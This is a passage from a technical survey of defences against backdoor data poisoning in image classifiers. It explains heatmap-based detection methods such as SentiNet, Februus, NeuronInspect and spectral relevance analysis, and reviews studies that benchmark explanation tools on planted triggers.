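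The defender still has to choose how much to delete. Zhao and Lao suggest 30%, which is 15,000 images on CIFAR-10. Deleting that many from unpoisoned CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy by only 0.1 points, but a defender with less data might lose more accuracy.

### Newer defences

Several recent methods follow training examples through the whole training run. *PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025), designed specifically for correct-label backdoors, tracks how each example affects the updates to the model's parameters and flags examples with a suspicious influence. But in May 2026, Yang and colleagues found that it missed most of the 20 poisoned images in their checkerboard attack because many clean images had similar scores.

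TellTale, the method in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* (2025), needs no trusted examples and works on images, audio and text. The paper reports detection accuracy of at least 95.52% in all its tests, which include Narcissus. Like PoisonSpot, TellTale may do worse against attacks developed later.

Poisoned examples with correct labels all belong to the target class, so a defender who knew that class could ignore the rest of the data. But the target class is hard to identify. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), none of the methods tested could identify it from a model trained on data poisoned by the Narcissus attack, although the paper's own method could remove the backdoor once it was given the right class.

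*SCR* (2026) compares a new detector with eight others on twelve attacks, four of which use correct labels. It counts a detector as failing if it catches less than 80% of the poisoned examples. This standard is lenient for correct-label attacks, because a detector could pass while leaving 100 of 500 poisoned images in the data, and Turner and colleagues planted working backdoors in half of the classes with 75.

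## Using heatmaps to find a trigger

A heatmap shows how much each part of an image contributed to a model's prediction. If a model labels a truck "bird" because of a small square in the corner, the heatmap should highlight the square. A defender can compute heatmaps without knowing what the trigger looks like, whether for training images, clean images given to a trained model, or new inputs as they arrive.

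A heatmap can show a trigger only if it comes from a model that has learned the backdoor. A clean model doesn't use the trigger, so its heatmap of the same picture would not single it out. Label checks work best with a model that never trained on the suspect labels, so a defender using both methods needs two models.

### How heatmap tools work

Input gradients are the simplest tool. Write f for the model's raw score for one class, such as "bird", and xᵢ for the brightness of pixel i. Then

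heat of pixel i = |∂f / ∂xᵢ|

If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the "bird" score by 0.05, the pixel's heat is about 5. The method is fast because one backward pass through the network gives these gradients for all the pixels. But Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, point out that a gradient measures how the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, not how much the pixel contributed to the score. A trigger that has already pushed the score nearly as high as it can go could have a small gradient.

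Grad-CAM works with a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. The layer contains many feature maps, each a coarse grid of numbers that shows where in the image the network has detected a certain pattern. Write Aₖ for feature map k. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight and adds up the weighted maps:

αₖ = the average of ∂f / ∂Aₖ over all positions in the grid

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose one feature map responds to small squares and has a weight of 2 for "bird", while another responds to wheels and has a weight of −1. In the corner with the trigger, the maps have values of 3 and 0, so the heat is 6. Over a wheel, they have values of 0 and 4, which gives −4, and the formula changes this to 0. The heatmap therefore highlights the corner but not the wheel. It has no more cells than the feature maps, so it shows roughly where the trigger is but not its exact outline.

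Occlusion needs no gradients. The defender covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. Suppose a picture of a truck has the trigger in its bottom-right corner, and the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.99. The defender divides the picture into nine cells and covers each in turn with a grey square. The table shows the probability of "bird" when each cell is covered.

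| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Middle | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Bottom | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

A cell's heat is 0.99 minus its number in the table. The heat is 0.96 in the bottom-right corner and at most 0.03 everywhere else, including the middle of the picture, where the truck is. But if the picture had contained two copies of the trigger in different cells, covering one would have left the other in place, and every cell might have looked unimportant.

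This example takes ten predictions, but moving a three-by-three patch one pixel at a time across a CIFAR-10 image takes 900. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) write in *NeuronInspect* that occlusion is effective but computationally intensive, and unsuitable when the important objects vary in size and shape.

LIME (short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides several parts at once. It divides the image into segments, makes many copies with random segments hidden, and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

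p(bird) ≈ w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

Here, zᵢ is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and copies that resemble the original count more in the fit. A weight of 0.9 for the segment with the square, and weights near zero for the rest, would mean that the prediction depends almost entirely on the square. Like occlusion, LIME needs only the model's outputs, so a defender can use it without seeing the parameters. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) note in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that such methods take longer to run and give only approximate explanations.

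### SentiNet

A heatmap always highlights something, even when there is no trigger. On an ordinary stop sign, it may highlight the word "STOP". Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, therefore test what the highlighted region does to other images. Their method checks inputs at prediction time:

1. Classify the input. Suppose the prediction is "speed limit".
2. Cut the image into segments along its edges and patterns, and classify each segment. Keep the two most confident classes other than "speed limit".
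3. Compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for "speed limit" and keep every area with at least 15% of the maximum heat.
4. Compute heatmaps for the other two classes and subtract the areas they share with the "speed limit" heatmap. In an example with a face-recognition network, the original heatmap covered both the trigger and the face, and the subtraction removed the face.
5. Paste what is left onto clean images and count how many of them the model now classifies as "speed limit".
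6. Fill the same region with random noise, paste it onto the clean images and record the model's average confidence.
7. Flag the input if these two numbers are unusual compared with those for clean inputs.

The noise shows whether the region changes predictions through its content or by covering part of the image. If a sticker makes the model classify 95 of 100 clean signs as "speed limit", while noise of the same shape leaves the average confidence at 0.9, the sticker's content must be responsible. A large piece of an ordinary sign might also change 60 predictions, but noise of that size might lower confidence to 0.4 because it too would hide most of each sign. The defender sets the boundary between normal and suspicious results using only clean images, so no examples of attacks are needed.

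SentiNet caught an average of 96.22% of attacks and correctly passed 95.36% of clean inputs. The table shows the five tests behind these averages.

| Network and test | What the attacker did | Attacks caught | Clean inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, noise as the neutral patch | Altered a finished network | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Faces, checkerboard as the neutral patch | Altered a finished network | 99.2% | 99.5% |
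| Traffic signs | Poisoned the training data | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet, one misleading patch | Left the network unchanged | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet, two misleading patches | Left the network unchanged | 99.2% | 95.3% |

The averages overstate how well SentiNet detects data poisoning. They count the face network twice and include an ImageNet network that had no backdoor and was attacked with patches designed to exploit weaknesses in an ordinary network. Only the traffic-sign network, from Gu and colleagues, had learned its backdoor from poisoned data. A flower sticker fooled it on 134 of 145 stop signs. SentiNet caught 114 of these and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. The researchers think the heatmaps were too coarse because they came from a layer with a 12-by-12 grid, compared with 16 by 16 in the face network.

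The method assumes that the trigger is small, occupies one connected area and works on almost any image. In tests, partly transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the image could escape detection and still fool the model about 90% of the time. Chou and colleagues also tried to design patches that fooled an ordinary network without showing up in its heatmap, but at best about 10% did both. An attacker who controls the training data has more freedom, because the model itself can learn from the attacker's examples.

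SentiNet takes about 2.5 seconds per image, which the researchers consider acceptable for face recognition but possibly too slow for driving.

### Februus

A driverless car that detects a trigger on a stop sign still has to decide whether to stop, so *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the suspicious region from the image. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap, replaces the hottest area with a plain box, and repaints the box with a generative network. The original model then classifies the repainted image.

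Repainting the region matters because removing it alone can lower accuracy by up to ten points. The generative network learns by filling in random holes in clean images, which do not need labels. The researchers chose to remove the largest area that lowered accuracy on held-out images by less than two points.

Each attack in the table succeeded 100% of the time without the defence.

| Dataset | Attack success with Februus | Triggered images classified correctly | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy with Februus |
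|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 90.1% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| German traffic signs | 0.00% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 0.12% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| Faces | 0.00% | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

The model therefore gave the right answer on triggered images nearly as often as on clean ones. The extra step took 6 to 30 milliseconds per image.

All these triggers were visible patches, such as a flower, a Post-it note or a facial tattoo. Februus did worse against a backdoor designed to work only on the faces of 50 of the 170 people in the dataset, reducing attack success from 97.95% to 15.24%. When a trigger covered a quarter of a traffic sign, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy dropped to 80.6% because Februus had to repaint so much of the sign.

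Doan and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the model to keep the trigger out of the heatmap. A weak version did not help the attacker. A strong version hid the trigger better but lowered accuracy and attack success. It also left the model with less than 20% confidence in its predictions, which a defender could notice.

Februus leaves the backdoor in the model, so every future input has to pass through Februus first. It would not repair poisoned training data either, because an image of a truck would still have the label "bird" after the trigger square was painted over.

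### NeuronInspect

SentiNet and Februus need an input that contains the trigger. Huang and colleagues designed NeuronInspect for a defender who has only a finished model and some clean images. NeuronInspect computes a heatmap for every possible class and checks whether any class's heatmaps differ from the rest. For example, the "speed limit" heatmap for an ordinary stop sign shows which pixels would push the model towards "speed limit". If "speed limit" is the target label, the heatmap may highlight the place where the trigger would go, even though the sign has no trigger on it.

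The heatmaps are input gradients, with negative gradients set to zero during the backward pass. The method measures three properties of each class's heatmaps:

- The total heat, which is lower if only a small area matters.
- The roughness, which is lower if the bright pixels form a smooth patch instead of scattered dots.
- The variation between images. For two images, this is the number of pixels that are bright in one heatmap but not in the other.

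The weighted sum of these is the class's score, and an unusually low score is suspicious. To judge what is unusual, the method computes

anomaly index = |score − median score| / median distance from the median

Suppose five classes score 10, 11, 12, 13 and 4. The median score is 11, and the distances from it are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 7. The median of those distances is 1, so the class that scored 4 has an index of 7. The method flags classes that score below the median and have an index above 2.

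On handwritten digits, the highest index was 1.77 for a clean network and between 3.64 and 6.67 for networks with a backdoor. On traffic signs, it was 1.34 for a clean network. The researchers then planted 20 backdoors in traffic-sign networks, combining two triggers, two positions and five sizes. NeuronInspect identified only the target class in every case, with an index between 3.04 and 4.03. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class, did the same in 11 cases and took ten times as long. NeuronInspect also detected a faint trigger covering the whole image, although the index was only 2.24.

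These results are little evidence of how often the method raises false alarms, because the paper reports only one clean network for each dataset, and one of the two came close to the threshold. All the backdoors on a dataset also had the same target class. The paper gives no rule for choosing the weight on variation between images, which is ten times as large for traffic signs as for digits. When each measure was used alone on a traffic-sign backdoor, variation between images flagged the target class and two classes that weren't targets, while total heat and roughness both missed the backdoor.

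*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) notes that the method assumes a backdoor shows up in heatmaps computed on the suspect network itself.

### Comparing heatmaps of clean and poisoned cases

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (*Explainability Matters*, 2021) tested backdoors in a network trained to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays. They used a public collection of 112,120 images and added small black squares to 40% of the training images, though even a single black pixel worked as a trigger.

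The researchers then computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for one X-ray with and without the trigger. The heatmap centred on the lungs until the trigger was added, which moved the heat towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. A heatmap from a middle layer showed the trigger's position more precisely, probably because a few black pixels are a simple pattern that early layers can detect.

This example is only an illustration, since the paper gives no detection rate. A real defender would have only the image with the trigger, and would have to recognise from one heatmap that the model should not be relying on the breastbone. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study triggers placed where a doctor would expect to see signs of disease.

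Another option is to compare heatmaps of the same image from different models. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared Grad-CAM heatmaps from a clean traffic-sign network and one with a backdoor. Adding a small square to a sign barely changed the clean network's heatmap. In the backdoored network, the heatmap for the target label focused on the square. The same happened with a trigger the researchers had reconstructed from the model, so the comparison does not require the attacker's original pattern. This evidence is also visual, and the paper does not count how often the difference appears.

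A defender could apply the same comparison to training data by computing each image's heatmap with both the suspect model and a trusted one. This might help with correct-label poisoning, where the trusted model should rely on the bird and the suspect model should rely on the trigger. But heatmaps from two clean models can also differ, so the defender would have to measure how much they normally do. The defender would also need a trusted model for the same task, and if that model were good enough to use, they might not need the suspect model at all.

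### Clustering the heatmaps of training images

Heatmaps are more useful on training data than on new inputs, because the training data already contains the poisoned examples. The defender can compute a heatmap for every image labelled "bird" and check whether some of the heatmaps highlight the same feature. A bright corner in one heatmap is weak evidence of a trigger, but the same bright corner in 100 would be hard to explain by chance. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) also describes a heatmap as more suspicious when several inputs share the same bright region.

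Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method for this called Spectral Relevance Analysis. It uses another heatmap tool, layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score among the pixels. Starting from the output, it works backwards and splits each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

Here, Rⱼ is neuron j's share of the score, and zᵢⱼ is what input i contributed to neuron j. If a neuron has a share of 0.9 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. The pixels' shares add up to the original score.

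The full analysis goes as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the later steps.
3. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is.
4. Divide the heatmaps into groups with spectral clustering, which can find groups of irregular shape.
5. Look at some images from each group to see what they have in common.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common formula for the third step:

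similarity = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between two heatmaps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, heatmaps 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.88, and heatmaps 3 apart have a similarity of 0.01.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used the method to find shortcuts that nobody had planted. In one well-known image collection, about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner. The method sorted the heatmaps for "horse" into four groups, two of which centred on the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse", just as it would with a planted trigger. The method also showed that another model recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the images, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by eye.

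Anders and colleagues looked at when such a method might be needed. They put a small patch on some CIFAR-10 images and searched for the patched images with spectral signatures, a filter by Tran and colleagues. The filter ranked the patched images perfectly (AUROC 1.0) when they came from other classes and were falsely labelled "airplane". The AUROC was barely above 0.5 when the patch was on a quarter of the real aeroplanes, with correct labels. This second result may matter less than it seems, because Turner and colleagues found that a simple patch on a quarter of a class usually failed to plant a strong backdoor. The model may therefore have made little use of the patch.

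The researchers then tested heatmap clustering on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of its images and trained a separate model. The heatmaps split clearly into coloured and plain digits in six of the ten cases. In some of the others, the model had barely learned to use the colour. But for the digit 8, the model often responded to the colour and the clustering still showed no clear split.

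To search large datasets, Anders and colleagues rank classes by how cleanly their heatmaps separate into groups. On ImageNet, a high rank was a good sign of an unintended shortcut, such as a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, but some of the lowest-ranked classes had shortcuts too. A person also has to judge which groups are suspicious. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups were ordinary pictures, and the suspicious one, showing bare male torsos, came third.

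Rare poison is probably harder to find than these shortcuts. Delzer and Bender report that the method works poorly when one group is much smaller than the others or when the features are complex. If a trigger changes position, its heatmaps could also end up in several groups. Delzer and Bender suggest clustering heatmaps from deeper layers, which can separate features that overlap in the image.

### Filtering first, then explaining

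A label filter can reduce the number of heatmaps to inspect, and the heatmaps could show what the poisoned images on its list have in common. A defender can combine the two checks like this:

1. Score every label using a model or frozen encoder that has not trained on the suspect labels. Shortlist the examples that fit their labels worst.
2. Train a classifier on all the data, including any poison, so that it learns the trigger.
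3. Use this classifier to compute a heatmap for the given label of each shortlisted example. Do the same for a random sample of other examples with that label.
4. Cluster the heatmaps and look for a small region that is common on the shortlist but rare in the random sample.
5. Cut out the region and paste it onto trusted images from other classes, then repeat with a neutral patch, as in SentiNet. If the region changes most predictions to the same label and the neutral patch does not, it is probably a trigger.
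6. Search the whole training set for the pattern, delete every match and retrain.

The last step can catch poisoned images that the label filter missed. In Turner and colleagues' filtering experiment, heatmaps of the roughly 20 poisoned images on the shortlist could have been enough to identify the square and find the other 80.

The shortlist also reduces false alarms. Suppose SentiNet had the same error rates on CIFAR-10 as on the poisoned traffic-sign network. Checking all 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, would flag 85 poisoned images and about 6,500 clean ones. Checking a shortlist of 20 poisoned and 280 clean images would flag 17 poisoned and about 37 clean ones, few enough for a person to look through. At the 2.5 seconds per image that Chou and colleagues measured on older hardware, the full check would take about 35 hours and the shortlist 12.5 minutes.

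A defender can make the pattern useless to the model instead of deleting the matching images. Anders and colleagues add the pattern to training images of other classes and continue training, so that it no longer predicts one label. This keeps the affected images, which may contain other useful information. With wrong-label poisoning, the defender would still have to correct the false labels.

These studies test parts of the procedure but not all of it together. Whether it works depends on the type of poisoning. With correct-label poisoning, the label filter may shortlist none of the poisoned images, so the defender would have to skip the filter and cluster the heatmaps of every image in each class. Computing Grad-CAM heatmaps for all 50,000 images would take about 5.6 hours at the speed Chou and colleagues measured. If the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, the defender has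 no small region to cut out. In label-only poisoning, the training images never contain the trigger, so their heatmaps cannot show it, even if the filter finds every false label.

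## What tests of explanation tools show

The SentiNet, Februus and NeuronInspect papers each test their own method. Other researchers have used backdoors to compare explanation tools more widely. Researchers who plant a backdoor know which trigger the model responds to, so they can check whether a tool highlights it. With an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain whether a heatmap that highlights a dog's ears is correct.

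Explanation tools are less useful when the user knows less about the backdoor. Depending on the test, the user can have an image that contains the trigger, know only the target label, or have no reason to suspect the model.

### Images that contain the trigger

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers, using three network designs (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet). Half of the models had one target label and a grey square trigger 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight target labels each, with small triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape. Some models learned triggers that were always in the bottom-right corner, and others learned triggers that could be anywhere.

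The researchers added the triggers to 100 test images and used seven tools to explain the resulting wrong answers. Three were Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME. Another three use gradients: plain input gradients, guided backpropagation (which drops negative gradients on the way back through the network) and guided Grad-CAM (which multiplies the heatmaps from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation). The last, feature ablation, hides blocks of pixels in a fixed grid.

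To score a heatmap, the researchers drew a box around its hottest area and compared it with a box around the trigger:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

A square trigger 40 pixels wide covers 1,600 pixels. If the tool's box contains the whole trigger plus a ten-pixel margin on each side, it covers 3,600 pixels, and the overlap is 1,600/3,600, or 0.44. If the box is the same size as the trigger but shifted left by half its width, the overlap is 800/2,400, or 0.33.

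To test whether the box contained what misled the model, the researchers replaced everything inside it with pixels from the original image. The recovery rate is how often the model then gave the right answer. The researchers also measured how many pixels still differed from the original.

The results of Lin and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that LIME alone can uncover the entire trigger. The table averages these results over all 36 models.

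| Tool | Average overlap | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 70% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 68% |
| Input gradients | 0.44 | 76% |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 72% |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 77% |
| LIME | 0.39 | 89% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 64% |

LIME had the best recovery rate, or tied for it, in 22 of the 36 models. But it had the best overlap in only two, and its highest overlap in any model was 0.70, probably because its boxes were too large. In the six models whose triggers differed in shape, LIME's overlap was at most 0.18, yet its recovery rate was between 75% and 100%. A tool that marked the whole image would get a perfect score on both recovery measures, because neither penalises a large box. A defender does not have the original image and would have to repaint the box, as Februus does, so a large box would destroy more of the picture.

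LIME also did worse with larger triggers. With a single target label, its average recovery rate was 94% for triggers 20 pixels wide but 67% for those 60 pixels wide. Input gradients did better on the largest triggers, at 74%.

Recovery rates depended on the network as much as on the tool. With a 40-pixel-wide trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM's recovery rate was 100% on ResNet-50 and 13% on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, occlusion recovered 92% of images when the largest trigger was in the corner, but only 15% when it was in a random position. Lin and colleagues explain that occlusion moves its window in fixed steps, which may not line up with the trigger. Before relying on any tool, a defender could plant a known trigger in a copy of their model and see which tools find it.

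A box that covers nearly all of a trigger may not be enough to remove it. In one AlexNet example, the box covered all but a few pixels of a small trigger, and those pixels still caused the wrong answer. The researchers see this as a problem for defences that clean inputs, including SentiNet and Februus.

They used each tool's default settings, and other settings might have given better results. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) also object that the test does not guarantee that the trigger alone causes the change in the prediction.

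### A comparison with an edge detector

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 backdoors of three types in an ImageNet classifier.

| Type | Triggers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
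| Natural feature | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 31% to 43% |

A patch trigger is a small picture pasted into a random part of the image. A style trigger changes the texture of the whole image, for example to look like jaguar fur. For natural-feature triggers, the researchers found photographs that already contained an object such as a fork and changed only their labels. This is an unusual case of label-only poisoning because the training images contain the trigger.

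The researchers first tested 16 heatmap tools on 100 images with patch triggers. They measured pixel by pixel how closely each heatmap matched the position of the patch. For comparison, they ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using the model.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, which produces the same picture for a clean model and a backdoored one. Five other tools, including LIME and input gradients, were modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the rest were no better.

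Casper and colleagues' good result for occlusion is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' earlier test. Casper and colleagues used patches 64 pixels wide in random positions, but Lin and colleagues had found that occlusion did badly on large triggers in random positions, with an overlap of 0.10 to 0.23 for triggers 60 pixels wide. The two studies scored the heatmaps differently and may have used windows of different sizes. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large features and combinations of features.

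### Drawing the trigger from the model

A heatmap can't show a trigger that is missing from the image. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested tools that create images from the model itself. The user picks a class, and the tool searches for a picture that makes the model predict it. For a patch, the search is

patch = the δ that maximises the average of p(target) over images with δ pasted on

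The researchers tested seven existing tools. One adjusts the pixels of a patch directly. TABOR works similarly but also penalises large patterns, because it is meant to find backdoor triggers. Four versions of feature visualisation create a whole image that strongly activates one neuron, either the output neuron for the target label or one deeper in the network. The seventh tool adjusts the internal values of an image generator so that the patch looks more like a real object.

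The researchers added two tools of their own. One retrains the image generator so that it can produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, looks for real pictures that have the same effect as artificial patches:

1. Create ten artificial patches that push the model towards the target label.
2. Record the model's features for these patches and for 265,457 small natural images.
3. Keep the 300 natural images whose features are most similar to those of the patches. Leave out any that the model already thinks might belong to the target class.
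4. Paste these 300 onto test images and keep the ten that raise the target label's probability most.

To test whether the results were useful, the researchers surveyed 1,000 people. Each person saw ten pictures from one tool for each backdoor, or pictures from all nine tools together, and chose the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single tool helped people find the right trigger more than half the time. The best were SNAFUE, the two tools that use an image generator, and one version of feature visualisation. TABOR's pictures looked essentially like random noise. Showing people the results of all nine tools worked best, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the tools helped much with the style triggers.

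Multiple-choice questions can make a tool look better than it is. The researchers suspect that some people picked the right answer because a meaningless picture happened to look more like that answer than like the other options.

The researchers also gave the tools information that a defender would usually lack. They ran each tool on the correct target label and, for triggers that worked on only one class of image, used images of that class. A defender who didn't know the target label would have to repeat the search for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and decide which results looked suspicious.

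A tool that scores low may still be useful. Casper and colleagues note that they used only 12 backdoors and that their survey design may have affected the results. They also expect real faults to be harder to find than backdoors, because a backdoor creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer.

### A competition with four secret triggers

The researchers then invited others to beat the record of 49% of survey answers correct. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team, led by Yun, did so with an improved version of the retrained image generator.

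The network also contained four natural-feature triggers that the organisers had kept secret. The table shows what the five entries guessed.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Prototype Generation | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| FEUD | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| TextCAVs | Found | Found | Found | Found |
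| Improved image generator | Found | Found | Found | Found |

This is strong evidence that a tool can reveal an unknown trigger, because the entrants had no list of options to choose from. The triggers were also fairly weak, with attack success rates between 18% and 40%.

TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures. It estimates how strongly the suspect model associates each word in a long list with the target label, does the same for a clean ImageNet model, and reports the words whose association is much stronger in the suspect model. The defender therefore needs a clean model for the same task, and a word on the list has to describe the trigger. The improved image generator also used differences between the suspect model and a clean one.

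None of the entries solved the problem of style triggers. The organisers suggest that current techniques may be unable to explain these triggers, or that survey participants may be unable to recognise them.

### A problem nobody mentioned

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a user who is not looking for a particular problem. Their hypothetical example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

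The researchers trained models on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In each dataset they linked one class to a signal, which was a small text tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The labels stayed correct, so the setup resembles correct-label poisoning of a whole class.

A model counted as relying on the signal if adding that signal to images of other classes made the model predict the linked class more than 85% of the time. It counted as normal if the figure was below 10% for every signal. Calculating this percentage is almost the same as calculating attack success.

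Their three measures compare heatmaps from the two kinds of model.

| Measure | What it compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The affected model's heatmap of an image with the signal, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the signal | The tool can find a signal that is in the image |
| Cause for concern | The affected and normal models' heatmaps of an image without the signal | The user would see nothing unusual |
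| False alarm | The affected and normal models' heatmaps of an image with the signal | A normal model would look suspicious |

The researchers compared the heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The next table shows the hand X-ray results for two of the four heatmap tools.

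| Measure | Tag, input gradients | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, input gradients | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Both tools highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but neither highlighted the blurred background. Guided backpropagation showed the tag most clearly, but it also produced similar images for the affected and normal models. Earlier research had found that such methods barely depend on the later layers of the network.

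False alarms were a serious problem. For the dog photographs, the researchers also compared the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one. With input gradients, the similarity was 0.76 for the normal model and 0.71 for the affected model, so the heatmap highlighted the tag at least as clearly when the model did not rely on it. This may be because a tag has sharp edges, which would also explain why the edge detector was so hard to beat.

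The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 is weak on the researchers' scale, so the two models' heatmaps of ordinary X-rays differed, but perhaps no more than those of two normal models would.

### Testing concepts instead of pixels

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen by the user. To test for a hospital tag, the user collects images with tags and images without them, and finds the direction v in feature space that separates the two groups. The method then computes

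sensitivity = ∇f(h) · v

Here, h is an image's features in one layer, f is the score for the class of interest, and the gradient ∇f(h) shows how the score changes as each feature changes. Suppose there are two features, the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so making the image more like the ones with tags would raise the score.

When the researchers tested for the relevant concept, TCAV revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. But when they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not distinguish the affected models from the normal ones. TCAV can therefore reveal reliance on the tag only if someone thinks to test for it.

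A third kind of tool ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. If the user started with an image that contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. This tool also requires the user to pick an image with the signal first.

### The study of 200 people

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge models that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group was warned about possible misleading signals and the other was not. Participants saw a model's predictions, usually with explanations from one tool, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). SmoothGrad, the heatmap tool in this study, averages the input gradients over many noisy copies of an image.

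The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Affected model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Affected model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people did not clearly reject the affected model, whichever tool they used. When they were warned, only those who used TCAV clearly rejected it, and the researchers limit this finding to visible signals.

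Explanations made people somewhat less confident in the affected model. Among people who received no warning, its median rating was 3 with every tool and 4 without any, and the researchers found these differences statistically significant. SmoothGrad and TCAV users also rated the affected model one point below the normal one. However, a rating of 3 is neutral and would not necessarily stop anyone from using the model.

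### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations contain more useful information than this study suggests. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model being explained relies on a misleading signal.

For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the explanations of 140 of these models, and the researchers tested it on the other 60. In theory, its loss measures how different the two sets of explanations are:

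loss ≈ 1 − D

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers were rarely good enough for this to hold, so the researchers used accuracy instead, for which guessing gives 50%.

The table shows the range of accuracies for three signals: a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image.

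| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential training images | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Concepts | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

On the three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps could be used to identify the model at least 98% of the time, even when the image lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. The researchers saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could have used for this.

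They also criticise the measures of Adebayo and colleagues as hard to interpret and impossible to compare across types of tool. In a test with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1.000 of perfect heatmaps. The difference was obvious in the classifier's accuracy, which was 51% with the noise and 82% with the perfect heatmaps.

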